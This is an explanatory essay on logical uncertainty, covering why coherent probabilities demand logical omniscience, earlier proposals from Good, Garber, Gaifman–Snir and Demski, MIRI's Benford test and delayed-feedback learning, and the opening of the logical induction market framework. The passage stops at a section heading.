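# Logical uncertainty: reasoners that cannot deduce everything, and what a theory of them would mean for AI alignment and AI capabilities

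## Uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a claim whose truth already follows from what one knows. For example, a programmer may have a program's full source code and input but not have run it. The code and input determine what the program will print, but the programmer may have no idea what that is, and may never find out if the computation is long enough. Standard probability theory, the usual tool for handling uncertainty, does not allow for this kind of uncertainty. Philosophers and logicians have worried about this gap since at least 1950, and AI safety researchers began working on it in the 2010s.

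Some researchers, including some at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have argued that alignment requires a theory of reasoners that lack the time to deduce everything. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Such a theory might also add to capabilities, meaning what an AI system can do, whatever its aim. In 2015, MIRI's *New report* presented a paper in which Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein argued that the tools for building "highly reliable artificial reasoners" required a better theory of this kind, and that no satisfactory one yet existed.

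In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) imagine a computer with an input wire and an output wire, running an algorithm that the observer knows. She may be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss she did not see. This uncertainty is empirical, and she can resolve it only by looking at the coin. She may also be unsure because the computer works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, and she doesn't know the digit. This uncertainty is logical, and with enough patience she could resolve it using pencil and paper, without observing anything new.

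Everyday problems usually mix empirical and logical uncertainty, and the logical part is easy to overlook. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* gives the example of choosing between quicksort and mergesort, two standard methods for sorting data. Quicksort is typically faster. One could find out whether it is faster on a particular dataset by running both, but by then the data would already be sorted and the choice would no longer matter.

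### What the probability axioms demand

Textbook probability rests on three axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* applies them to sentences. No probability is below 0. Every logical truth has probability 1. If two sentences are logically incompatible, the probability that one or the other holds is the sum of their probabilities.

These are enough to rule out the programmer's state of mind. Let K stand for everything the programmer is certain of: the code, the input, the rules of the programming language. So P(K) = 1. Let A be the sentence "the program prints 1", and suppose that A does in fact follow from K. Then "K and not A" is a contradiction, and its probability is 0. Since K is true either along with A or along with not-A, and these cases exclude each other,

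P(K) = P(K and A) + P(K and not A), that is, 1 = P(K and A) + 0.

A is at least as probable as "K and A", so P(A) = 1. If K had implied that the program does not print 1, the same steps would have given P(A) = 0. The derivation does not depend on whether anyone has found the deduction from K to A, or on how long that deduction is, so it applies equally to a program that finishes in a second and one that needs a billion years.

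Garrabrant and colleagues reach the same result with a shorter, odder argument. Probability theory requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because any truth of arithmetic follows from any other. A perfectly rational reasoner must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2.

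Logicians call probabilities coherent when they respect every logical relation among sentences. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) states coherence as three conditions: a trivially true sentence gets probability 1, equivalent sentences get the same probability, and P(X) = P(X and Y) + P(X and not Y) for any sentences X and Y. Any sentence provable from the axioms one accepts is, given those axioms, equivalent to a trivial truth, so it gets probability 1 even if nobody has proved it yet.

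A reasoner with coherent probabilities therefore knows every consequence of everything it knows, a property called logical omniscience. The same problem arises in the formal logic of knowledge, which also models people as perfect reasoners, and *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) traces it to a 1962 book by Jaakko Hintikka, a logician in that field. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) treat omniscience as close to the core of classical Bayesian rationality, the view that a rational mind holds coherent probabilities and updates them on evidence. They point out that real agents are far from omniscient. An agent might know the true laws of physics and the exact starting state of its universe and still be able to work out the consequences only very roughly.

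### Two bets for ninety cents

The best-known defence of the probability axioms is the Dutch book argument. Suppose that a person who believes a sentence to degree 0.4 will pay up to 40 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the sentence is true, and will sell the same bet for 40 cents or more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* defines a Dutch book as a set of such bets that entails a sure loss "on the basis of deductive logic alone". Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued in the 1920s and 1930s that a rational person's degrees of belief should not allow a Dutch book, and that only degrees of belief that obey the axioms rule one out.

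Suppose a program must print either 0 or 1 and then stop. A reasoner who has not run it assigns a probability of 0.5 to the output 0 and 0.4 to the output 1. A bettor buys a bet on each output from the reasoner at those prices, for 0.90 in total. Exactly one of the bets pays 1, so the bettor gains 0.10 whatever the program prints. The bettor has not run the program either, and only needs to know that it must print one of the two outputs. If the reasoner's probabilities had added up to 1.10, the bettor would have sold both bets instead, taking in 1.10 and paying out 1.

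Making the numbers add up to 1, say 0.5 and 0.5, still leaves the reasoner open to a Dutch book. Suppose another bettor ran the program last night and saw it print 1. She buys the bet on 1 for 0.50 and collects 1. The reasoner's loss follows from the code by deductive logic alone, since it was logically impossible for the program to print 0, so this is also a Dutch book by the definition above. The reasoner could have protected itself only by assigning 1 to the output 1 and 0 to the output 0, and to find those numbers it would have had to work out what the program does.

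Many cases lie between an obvious relation and a full run of the program. Two programs might always print opposite digits, although the shortest proof of this fills ten million pages. Anyone who has the proof can make the same ninety-cent purchase from a reasoner who gives 0.5 to "program A prints 1" and 0.4 to "program B prints 1". To avoid every such loss, the reasoner would have to know every logical relation between the sentences it bets on, however long the proof. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, the philosopher Ellery Eells complained in 1990 that to run a Dutch book in de Finetti's sense, a bookmaker need only know one logical fact that the other party does not.

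Losing to a better-informed opponent does not seem to be a sign of irrationality. People already think this way about coins: someone who bets at even odds against a person who has peeked at the coin is unlucky, but nobody would call his beliefs incoherent. Under the betting argument, however, the same kind of loss counts as irrational when the missing information is logical. A sensible standard would require protection against a bettor who merely notices that the output must be 0 or 1, but not against every bettor who has done a longer computation. In logical inductors, the model that Garrabrant and colleagues proposed, the dividing line is how much computing the bettor can do.

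### Programs as sentences of arithmetic

Researchers need a fixed language to state claims about programs precisely, and they mostly use Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. The axioms cover zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication, and induction, the principle that if something holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number. A proof in PA is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a fixed rule, so a machine can check it line by line.

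A theory of whole numbers can express facts about software because one can code a program's run as a number. A run that ends is a finite series of snapshots of the machine's memory. Each snapshot is a string of symbols, so one can code it as a number, and then code the whole series as a single number. Checking that each snapshot follows from the previous one comes down to addition and multiplication on the codes. "This program prints 1 on input 7" then becomes a sentence of arithmetic, "there is a number that codes a complete run of this program, starting from input 7 and ending with 1 printed".

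If the program does stop and print 1, PA can prove the sentence, because one can write out the number and verify it. The same holds for every computable function, meaning every function whose values some program can compute in finitely many steps. Garrabrant and colleagues stress that one can write the sentence without computing the value. It can take a minute to write a sentence about a program that would run for a thousand years, and coherence requires assigning that sentence the correct probability, 0 or 1, as soon as it is written.

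Coherent probabilities allow uncertainty only about sentences that PA can neither prove nor refute, so, as Yuan points out, they cannot represent uncertainty about the digits of π or the result of any other computation that eventually finishes.

Most people know that 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count to tell whether a long sum of ones is even. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore separate what a reasoner has already worked out from what it could work out later. They model the growth of its knowledge with a deductive process, which adds a finite batch of proved sentences to a list each day. In their standard example, the list on day n holds every theorem that PA can prove in at most n characters. They compare the process to a community of mathematicians who send machine-checked proofs to a public database. The reasoner sees the list and must assign probabilities to sentences not yet on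 it.

Some limit on effort is also necessary, and theorists usually take it to be polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps may grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. At n = 100, a procedure that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, or about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. P versus NP, still an open question in December 2026, is whether every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) uses it as an example of a statement in which people have rough degrees of confidence without a proof.

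### What would make such a number reasonable

MacFie also points out that the best possible degree of confidence in a single mathematical claim is its truth value, 0 or 1, and a program could have that value written into it by luck. So it makes little sense to ask whether 0.7 was a good probability for one isolated claim. Instead, one can judge a method across a whole family of questions, weighing its accuracy against the computation it uses. With unlimited computation the problem disappears, because the method can find the answers. Under a tight limit, it may be hard to do better than giving each possible value of a far-off digit of π a probability of 1/10, or, if someone reveals that the digit is odd, giving 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 a probability of 1/5 each.

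Barak's *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique, or do algorithms believe in unicorns?* uses a puzzle to show that easily computed evidence can change such numbers. Someone is given a graph, a set of points with lines joining some of the pairs, and told that it contains exactly one largest clique, where a clique is a group of points that are all joined to one another. The graph determines whether point 17 is in the largest clique, but finding that clique is a hard computation.

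Say there are 10,000 points and the clique has 91. Before we examine any lines, a fair starting probability that point 17 belongs to the clique is 91 in 10,000, a little under 1%. Counting the lines at point 17 takes almost no time. If there are fewer than 90, the point cannot belong and the probability drops to 0. If there are noticeably more than average, the probability should go up, since members of a clique tend to have extra lines. Barak works out an adjustment of this kind with Bayes' rule, the ordinary formula for updating on evidence, even though nothing about the graph is random once it is given. He does not have a general theory of such adjustments, which he says is yet to be discovered.

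### Earlier attempts

The statistician I. J. Good included a short section on degrees of belief in mathematical theorems in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950). He counted a body of beliefs as reasonable until reasoning turned up a contradiction in it. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed relaxing the rule that a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so that the rule applies only once the reasoner has proved the implication. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open what the probabilities should be while the reasoner suspects a connection but cannot yet prove it.

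Daniel Garber's 1983 paper *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* approaches the subject from the philosophy of science. In 1915 Einstein argued for general relativity by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had established more than half a century before. On the Bayesian account, this should not have supported the theory. If the evidence e is already certain, P(e) = 1, and conditioning on e leaves the theory's probability unchanged. Garber's answer was that Einstein had learned something new, that his theory entailed the old observation. A logically omniscient reasoner could never make that discovery, so assuming omniscience undermines the Bayesian account of ordinary science as well as of mathematics. Garber also thought it absurd that, under Bayesian theory, people are irrational if they don't know the least prime above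 one million, but not if they don't know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

Garber's remedy was to use a small language made for the problem at hand, which treats "the theory entails the evidence" as a single unit and does not represent its internal structure. Coherence then no longer forces its probability to be 0 or 1. Garber added one condition, that anyone certain of A and of "A entails B" must be certain of B, and proved that the entailment sentences could still have probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, apart from one trivial exception.

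The philosopher David Corfield, commenting on Yuan's article, gave an example of the kind of learning this allows. Someone has derived a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off and is 50% sure of it. A friend points out that with the height set to zero, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. If the chance of the formula being wrong and still passing this test was 10%, confidence should rise to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%, even though the person knew the ring's area all along. Garber's scheme permits this update but also permits almost any other starting numbers, so it shows that logical learning can be consistent but doesn't determine which beliefs are reasonable.

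Economists and computer scientists studied the limits of reasoning by asking how a limited reasoner should act. Herbert Simon's work on bounded rationality concerned decision makers with limited knowledge and computing power, and in 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald studied how a machine should choose which computations are worth its time. Haim Gaifman, who had formalized coherence for sentences of logic in 1964, later wrote on probabilities for reasoners with limited resources. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) reports that Gaifman saw an important and neglected obstacle in the fact that probabilities over a language's sentences become harder to compute as the language becomes more expressive. The paper also shows that, for a language as rich as arithmetic, no program can carry out several natural proposals.

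## Probabilities over arithmetic, and what a usable account must provide

The most direct way to handle logical uncertainty would be to put one coherent probability distribution over all the sentences of arithmetic and update it on proofs and observations. The philosopher Hilary Putnam set two requirements for such projects. The language had to be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and the probabilities had to be accessible, because he thought of a system of inductive logic as the design for a "learning machine". Mercier and colleagues prove that no coherent distribution meets both requirements if the language contains arithmetic and "accessible" means computable by a program.

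### The Gaifman–Snir conditions

The framework they examine most closely comes from a 1982 paper by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir, who started with the language of arithmetic and added a few empirical symbols, for instance a predicate that holds of n if the nth observed swan is white. They then considered every way of interpreting this language, or model, in which the objects are the ordinary natural numbers and the arithmetical symbols have their ordinary meanings. The models agree about sums and products and differ only about the swans. A probability function P has to satisfy three conditions:

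- P(A) = 1 if A is true in every model.
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if no model makes A and B both true.
- P(some number has property F) is the limit, as n grows, of P(at least one of 0, 1, ..., n has F).

Logicians call the last one Gaifman's condition. It also determines the probability of general claims. For example, the probability that every swan is white is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n swans are white.

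This seems reasonable for swans, but the conditions are extreme for pure arithmetic. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, contains no empirical symbols, so it is true in every model or false in every model. P must give it probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, even if PA can neither prove nor refute it. A Gaifman–Snir reasoner therefore starts out knowing every truth about the natural numbers, whereas logical omniscience would only require knowing what PA can prove.

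### A probability function that would define truth

Mercier and colleagues ask whether arithmetic can at least define such a function. A function is arithmetically definable if some formula of arithmetic picks out, for each sentence and each n, a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of the sentence's probability. This is a weak requirement, because every computable function meets it, and so do many uncomputable ones.

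Suppose a Gaifman–Snir function P is definable. Then one can write a formula T(s) that holds of a sentence s of pure arithmetic exactly when P(s) = 1, by requiring that for every n, the nth approximation to P(s) lies within 2⁻ⁿ of 1. Every true sentence of arithmetic has probability 1, and every false one has probability 0, because its negation is true. So T holds of exactly the true sentences.

Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no formula of arithmetic can do this. If T existed, one could build a sentence L equivalent to "T does not hold of L", a formal version of the liar paradox. Since T holds of exactly the true sentences, L would be true if and only if it were not true, which is a contradiction. P therefore cannot be definable, and no program can compute it.

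Gaifman and Snir knew this, and proposed to count P as definable if arithmetic can define its values on simple empirical sentences, such as "swan 50 is white and swan 51 is not", since those values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues reply that these sentences contain no arithmetic except the names of numbers, so adding arithmetic to the language would have had little point.

Gaifman's condition cannot be dropped alone, because it follows from the other two. If a model contains only the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, "some number has F" is true in it exactly when one of the numbered cases is. Keeping Gaifman's condition and admitting models with extra objects does not help either. The sentence "this program halts" means "some number codes a complete run of this program". If the program halts, PA proves the sentence, so its probability is 1. If the program runs forever, PA can refute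 each candidate number, so every finite list of candidates has probability 0 of containing one that works. By Gaifman's condition, the sentence's probability is the limit of these probabilities, which is also 0. P would then solve the halting problem, which no program can do. The same argument works for sentences with more layers of "some" and "every", so P agrees with the truth on all of them.

### Settling for provability

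Mercier and colleagues therefore replace truth in every model with provability in PA. P(A) must be 1 if PA proves A, and P(A or B) must equal P(A) + P(B) if PA proves that A and B are not both true. These ordinary coherence conditions still require logical omniscience, but P no longer has to match the truth of sentences that PA leaves open.

Arithmetic can define functions of this kind. The construction starts with the theorems of PA and goes through all sentences in a fixed order. It adds each sentence to the collection unless the collection already refutes it, in which case it adds the negation. The result is a completion of PA, a consistent collection that contains all the theorems and, for every sentence, either the sentence or its negation. Let P be 1 for sentences in the collection and 0 for the rest. Conditioning does not change a probability of 0 or 1, so evidence could never change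 this P. The paper therefore also mixes several completions that start from different empirical assumptions. A mixture with weights of, say, 0.3 and 0.7 does respond to evidence.

The difficulty is in the word "unless". A program can search for a refutation, but if there is none the search never ends. The program can only guess that no refutation exists and change its answer if it finds one. Functions like this are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right value, but no one can tell at any point how close the current guess is, or even whether it is too high or too low. Statisticians also rely on long-run results, as the paper acknowledges, but they usually have some idea of how fast their methods converge.

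No program can compute a coherent P to any desired accuracy. If one could, a program could go through the sentences in order again, this time using P to choose between each sentence and its negation. The choices made so far have some positive probability, which splits between adding the next sentence and adding its negation, so at least one of the two options has positive probability. The program would compute both probabilities more and more accurately until one was definitely above 0, then choose that option. Continuing forever, it would produce a completion of PA, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out. The result also excludes programs that can only approach P steadily from below, or steadily from above.

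Mercier and colleagues do not find a computable probability function that learns logically. One of their suggestions is to require only that someone who has learned A and "A implies B" be certain of B, which is close to Garber's condition. They do not cite MIRI researchers' work on this question from 2015 and 2016, in which coherence is required only in the limit, not at every finite stage.

### Learning general laws

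Some years before that work, Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, listed the properties they wanted in a prior over sentences, meaning the probabilities a reasoner starts with. To let the reasoner confirm general laws, they combined Gaifman's condition with a principle they credit to Antoine Augustin Cournot, that anything possible should have a probability above zero. The strongest form of Cournot's principle contradicts Gaifman's condition, so they used a weaker form and proved that priors satisfying both exist.

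It is easy to see why these two conditions produce learning. Let G be "every case holds" and let Cₙ be "the first n cases hold". Since G implies Cₙ,

P(G given Cₙ) = P(G) / P(Cₙ).

Cournot's principle makes P(G) positive, say 0.1. Gaifman's condition makes P(Cₙ) fall towards P(G) as n grows. The reasoner's confidence in the law is P(G)/P(Cₙ), which is 50% when P(Cₙ) has fallen to 0.2, 91% when it has fallen to 0.11, and tends to 1.

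Will Sawin and Abram Demski found a drawback of this in July 2013, in a report that MIRI released in December 2014. If a program becomes certain, in the limit, of every true law of the form "for every x, this checkable thing holds", and its beliefs satisfy some plausible coherence properties, then it gives arbitrarily low probability in the limit to some short true sentences of the form "for every x there is a y such that...".

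A self-referential sentence shows how this can happen. Let S be the sentence "after every day there is a later day on which the program gives S a probability below 1%". Suppose S is false. Then from some day on, the program always gives S a probability of at least 1%. Each instance of this law can be checked by running the program, so the program becomes certain of the law. But the law implies that S is false, so coherence requires the probability of S to go to 0, which contradicts the law. S must therefore be true, which means that its probability is below 1% on infinitely many days and can never settle above 1%.

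Garrabrant and colleagues point out that, as a result, the prior Hutter's group proposed has no computable approximation. If a reasoner's beliefs are approximable, coherent in the limit, and never certain without proof, some true laws will not reach probability 1, however many instances the reasoner has seen. That seems a tolerable loss, since many confirmed cases don't make mathematicians certain of a law either.

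### Demski's prior and the induction axioms

In 2012, Demski proposed a coherent prior that a program can approximate. The post *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a simplified version, in which a process draws sentences at random and keeps each one that is consistent with those already kept. Every sentence has a nonzero chance of being drawn. The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that the process ever keeps it.

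This prior has trouble with PA itself, whose principle of induction is an infinite family of axioms, one for each property that the language can express. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, explains that Demski's prior treats these axioms as independent, so the probability that they are all true is zero. If each axiom had a probability of 0.9, for example, the probability that a hundred of them were all true would be about 1 in 38,000, and it would approach zero as more axioms were added.

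According to Soares, the same happens with Solomonoff induction, the standard idealised method for predicting a string of bits, which gives more weight to predictions from shorter programs. One can list the sentences of arithmetic and let the nth bit stand for the truth value of the nth sentence, but the event that all of PA's axioms are true then has probability zero. Conditioning on it means dividing by zero, so the reasoner cannot calculate how likely a claim is given PA.

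One could add the axioms by hand before the sampling starts, but then the reasoner could not learn to accept such a theory. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty A Modification to the Demski Prior* offers a better remedy, which is to draw random programs instead of single sentences and treat whatever a program prints as a list of claims. A fairly short program can print all the induction axioms. If it is k bits long, each draw produces it with probability at least 2⁻ᵏ, so the whole infinite family gets a positive probability.

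### What to ask for instead

Because exact coherence is out of reach, researchers listed properties that a good limited reasoner should have and checked which ones were compatible. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) lists twelve. Their longer 2016 paper listed seventeen, and the 2017 paper keeps only the twelve that their method satisfies. It omits learning general laws, being efficient in practice, concentrating effort on claims that matter for a decision, giving sensible answers about impossible suppositions, and using old evidence.

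The first requirement is computability. A program must output probabilities every day and refine them, but they need to be coherent only in the limit. Without computability, there may be correct probabilities that nobody can find, as with Gaifman and Snir's functions.

Coherence in the limit is not enough, because it does not constrain the reasoner's probabilities on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues consider two claims about a slow program, that it outputs 0 on input 7 and that it outputs 1 on input 7. A reasoner could be 100% sure of both until the program finished, then correct itself, and still be coherent in the limit, but its probabilities would have been useless while anyone needed them. The list therefore also includes approximate consistency along the way, which means that once the reasoner can see that the claims exclude each other, their probabilities should add up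 to no more than 1.

Consistency alone does not determine what probabilities a reasoner should assign. A reasoner could be almost sure that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 9, and split the small remainder among the other nine digits, without breaking any rule of logic. If it has no proof and no quick way to compute the digit, it should go by how often similar claims have been true, which here means giving each digit about 10%. A reasoner should also be calibrated. If the claims it rates at 30% turn out to be true 80% of the time, people cannot rely on its probabilities.

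A reasoner should also avoid probabilities of 0 and 1 for anything it has not proved or refuted, since Bayes' rule can never move a belief away from either value, even if the belief is mistaken. The list extends this requirement to whole theories with infinitely many axioms, where Demski's original prior fails it.

Conditional probabilities are on the list because a reasoner has to be able to take in new information, including new proofs. Simply conditioning on each proved statement can go badly wrong. Suppose a reasoner gives A a probability of 1/2, and someone proves to it that A implies B, where B had seemed independent of A and also had probability 1/2. Conditioning on the implication rules out the case in which A is true and B is false, which had probability 1/4, so the probability of A falls to (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3. Two more implications of the same kind lower it to 1/5 and then 1/9. Someone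 who chooses which valid proofs to show the reasoner can therefore push the probability of A as low as they like. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* develops this idea into a theorem, using a more careful construction. *An Untrollable Mathematician* later presented a prior by Sam Eisenstat that nobody can manipulate in this way and that still converges to a coherent distribution.

Finally, a reasoner should know its own beliefs. Its probabilities come from a program, so claims about them are sentences of arithmetic. Without self-knowledge, it might assign a claim 90% probability while being 90% sure that its probability for that claim is below 50%, and so mispredict its own bets. Garrabrant and colleagues are less sure about this item than about the others. People seem to know some things without knowing that they know them, and it is unclear where the regress of knowing that one knows should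 stop.

### Respecting logical relations

In April 2016, MIRI researchers announced methods that each achieved part of this. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, dealt with logical relations. Their reasoner is a program M that gives every sentence A a probability Mₙ(A) on day n. They consider sequences of sentences A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on that some program can write out in polynomial time, even if proving the sentences would take far longer. M is inductively coherent if it satisfies three conditions for all such sequences:

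- Mₙ(0 = 1) tends to 0.
- If PA proves that each Aₙ implies Aₙ₊₁, then Mₙ(Aₙ) converges.
- If PA proves, for each n, that exactly one of Aₙ, Bₙ and Cₙ is true, then Mₙ(Aₙ) + Mₙ(Bₙ) + Mₙ(Cₙ) tends to 1.

These conditions concern the nth sentence on day n, so M cannot meet them by waiting for a proof of each sentence. Suppose every Aₙ is a theorem, and let Bₙ and Cₙ both be "0 = 1". Exactly one of the three is true for each n, and the probabilities of Bₙ and Cₙ tend to 0, so Mₙ(Aₙ) must tend to 1. For large n, M is therefore confident in Aₙ by day n, even if the shortest proofs grow so quickly that no search would have found them by then. The conditions also apply to a sequence that repeats a single sentence, so M is coherent in the limit as well.

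The paper shows that such a program exists by using the modified Demski prior. On day n, the prior draws 2ⁿ random programs, runs each for 2ⁿ steps, and adds the sentences each one prints to a collection unless it finds a contradiction using proofs of up to about 2ⁿ symbols. If some program prints a sequence of theorems, that program will almost certainly be drawn eventually, and the contradiction search will eventually remove false sentences that would have kept the theorems out. The computation is enormous, and the guarantee covers only the day by which M recognises a pattern, not how long that day's computation takes.

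The paper concedes that M need not give 10% to "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7". The conditions on M all concern what PA can prove about groups of sentences, and none involves the frequency of 7s among earlier digits.

### The Benford test

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) is about frequencies. Its test uses Benford's law, by which the first digit of many naturally occurring numbers is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), or about 30.1% for a 1, 17.6% for a 2 and 4.6% for a 9. The powers of 3 provably follow the law. The power 3ᵏ begins with a 1 exactly when the fractional part of k × log₁₀(3) is below log₁₀(2), or about 0.30103, and these fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1.

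The test applies this to a sequence that starts with 3³ = 27 and 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987. The third number is a tower of exponents containing that many 3s, and probably nobody will ever know its first digit. All of these numbers are powers of 3, so the sensible probability that one of them begins with a 1 is about 30.1%. A program passes the Benford test if, within a fixed time limit, it gives the claim "the nth number begins with a 1" a probability that tends to 0.30103 as n grows.

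Anyone could pass by writing the number into the program, so there is a general version. It covers every class of decidable sentences whose truth values look like tosses of a biased coin with some chance p of "true". To make "look like" precise, let a fast program k bits long pick out any subset of the class it likes. Among the first m sentences it picks, the share of true ones must differ from p by less than

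c × k × √(log log m) / √m

for some constant c. A real coin would pass this with probability 1. In effect, no simple and fast rule can find a part of the class with a noticeably different frequency. That the first digits in the Benford sequence behave like this is a plausible conjecture, and nobody has proved it.

To assign a probability to a sentence, the algorithm that passes the general test searches for a simple class that contains the sentence, and then for any subclass with a suspiciously different share of true sentences. If it finds none, it uses the share of true sentences in the class as the probability. The main drawback, according to the version that Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) published under the same title, is that the algorithm is not designed to satisfy the probability axioms as its computing power grows. It is unclear whether the probabilities converge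 for a sentence that is neither provable nor refutable.

### Learning when the answers come late

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) took the same aim further in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*. They borrowed a standard set-up from machine learning, in which a learner must find out which forecasters in a pool to follow. In their version, the learner sees the results of small computations and predicts larger and larger ones, so the wait for each answer keeps growing.

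The usual method is to trust the forecasters with the best record, but it fails when results come after long delays. Imagine a series of fair coins. Everyone predicts the first coin once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times and so on, always before seeing that coin's result. A careful forecaster says 50% every time and has a squared error of 0.25 per prediction. One gambler is always certain of heads and another is always certain of tails, so each has an error of 0 or 1 per prediction. After three coins there have been 111 predictions, and the careful forecaster's total error is 27.75. If the third coin lands heads, the heads gambler's total is at most 11. After every coin, the gambler who called it correctly has the lowest total, so a learner that follows the best record will keep switching between the gamblers and never settle on the careful forecaster.

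When the algorithm EvOp compares forecasters, it counts a prediction only if it was made after the result of the previous counted prediction was known. That leaves one prediction per coin, and the gamblers lose steadily on those, with an average error of 0.5 against 0.25. If some forecaster in the pool makes the best possible predictions on a subsequence, EvOp's predictions on that subsequence converge to that forecaster's.

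EvOp is slow. In the coin example, it needs more than a billion predictions to get ten usable comparisons, and according to the paper, calling its general bounds weak "is an understatement". EvOp also has no guarantee for a pool of good forecasters without a perfect one. The proof covers only random outcomes. Extending it to fixed computations would require a definition of what looks random to efficient forecasters, and the paper does not offer a satisfactory one.

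### Why the two halves did not fit together

MIRI presented inductive coherence and EvOp as solutions to separate subproblems and reported that neither seemed to help with the other's. One reason is that a frequency learner such as EvOp handles one question at a time, copying the frequency from a comparison group or the probability from a trusted forecaster. It never checks a sentence against its negation or its consequences, and Garrabrant and colleagues saw no reason to expect that EvOp's probabilities for "this program outputs 1" and "it does not" would add up to 1.

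Inductive coherence has the opposite problem. Its algorithm collects definite claims and discards those that lead to contradictions. Before the proof search reaches a distant digit of π, neither the claim that the digit is a 7 nor the claim that it is a 3 has led to a contradiction. The randomly drawn programs determine which claim enters the collection, and nothing in the procedure ties this to how often earlier digits were 7s. Averaging the two methods' answers would generally lose both guarantees.

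Soares thought neither paper especially compelling on its own, and was more interested in the clash between the simple brute-force methods for the two aims. Attempts to combine the methods' advantages led within months to logical induction, which treats probabilities as prices in a market.

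## Logical induction: a market that prices unproved sentences

Logical induction gets both kinds of good behaviour, respect for logical relations and sensible frequencies, from one condition about betting. Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices for shares in sentences. A share pays a dollar if its sentence is true. If the reasoner gives a sentence a probability of 0.70 today, it must buy or sell as many shares as anyone asks for at 70 cents each. The condition, called the logical induction criterion, is that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profit from these prices while risking only a limited amount. A reasoner that satisfies it is called a logical inductor.

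### Prices, traders and worlds

In this setting, a market is a series of price lists that a program produces, one a day. The price of sentence A on day n is Pₙ(A), a fraction between 0 and 1. The prices are supposed to be good guesses about sentences the deductive process has not yet listed.

A trader is also a program. Given n, it outputs an order for day n in time polynomial in n, so it can do more computing on later days. The order lists how many whole or fractional shares to buy or sell, and these amounts may depend on every price up to and including that day's. For example, one trader compares the prices of A and "not not A", which mean the same thing. It buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, each in an amount equal to the price gap. If A costs 0.40 and "not not A" costs 0.50, the trader buys a tenth of a share of A for 0.04 and sells a tenth of a share of "not not A"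 for 0.05. It keeps the extra 0.01 whether A is true or false.

The amounts a trader buys or sells must change continuously with the prices. Otherwise a trader could exploit a sentence such as "today's price of this sentence is below 0.50", which can be written in arithmetic. If the price is below 0.50, the sentence is true and buyers profit. If the price is 0.50 or more, the sentence is false and sellers profit. A trader that bought at every price below 0.50 and sold at every other price would therefore profit wherever the reasoner set the price. An order that changes continuously from buying to selling has to pass through zero, so at some price the trader does nothing.

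Many shares stay unsettled for a long time, so the definition must include a way to value them. A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. A world is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence on that day's list true and respects the meanings of "not", "and", "or" and "if". Plausible worlds can contain contradictions that the deductive process has not yet exposed. On an early day, for instance, the millionth digit of π may be both 3 and 7 in some plausible world. A trader's net worth in a world is its cash, which may be negative, plus a dollar for each share it owns in a sentence that is true there, minus a dollar for each share it has sold in such a sentence.

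Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with two sentences A and B such that PA proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 0.20 and ten of B at 0.30, for 5 in total. At first there is a plausible world in which both sentences are false and the trader is down by 5. Once "A or B" is on the list, at least one of them is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least 10 and the trader is up by at least 5, although neither A nor B will ever be proved.

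A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all worlds plausible on each day, is bounded below but not above. The lower bound must hold in all the plausible worlds, but the profit only needs to grow without limit in some of them. A market is a logical inductor over a given deductive process if no efficient trader exploits it.

This is much weaker than ruling out every Dutch book. The bettor who ran a program last night and saw it print 1 can still buy her share for 0.50 and collect a dollar. The market would violate the criterion only if she had an efficient method of winning such bets forever while never risking more than some fixed sum.

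### Why the price of a theorem must rise

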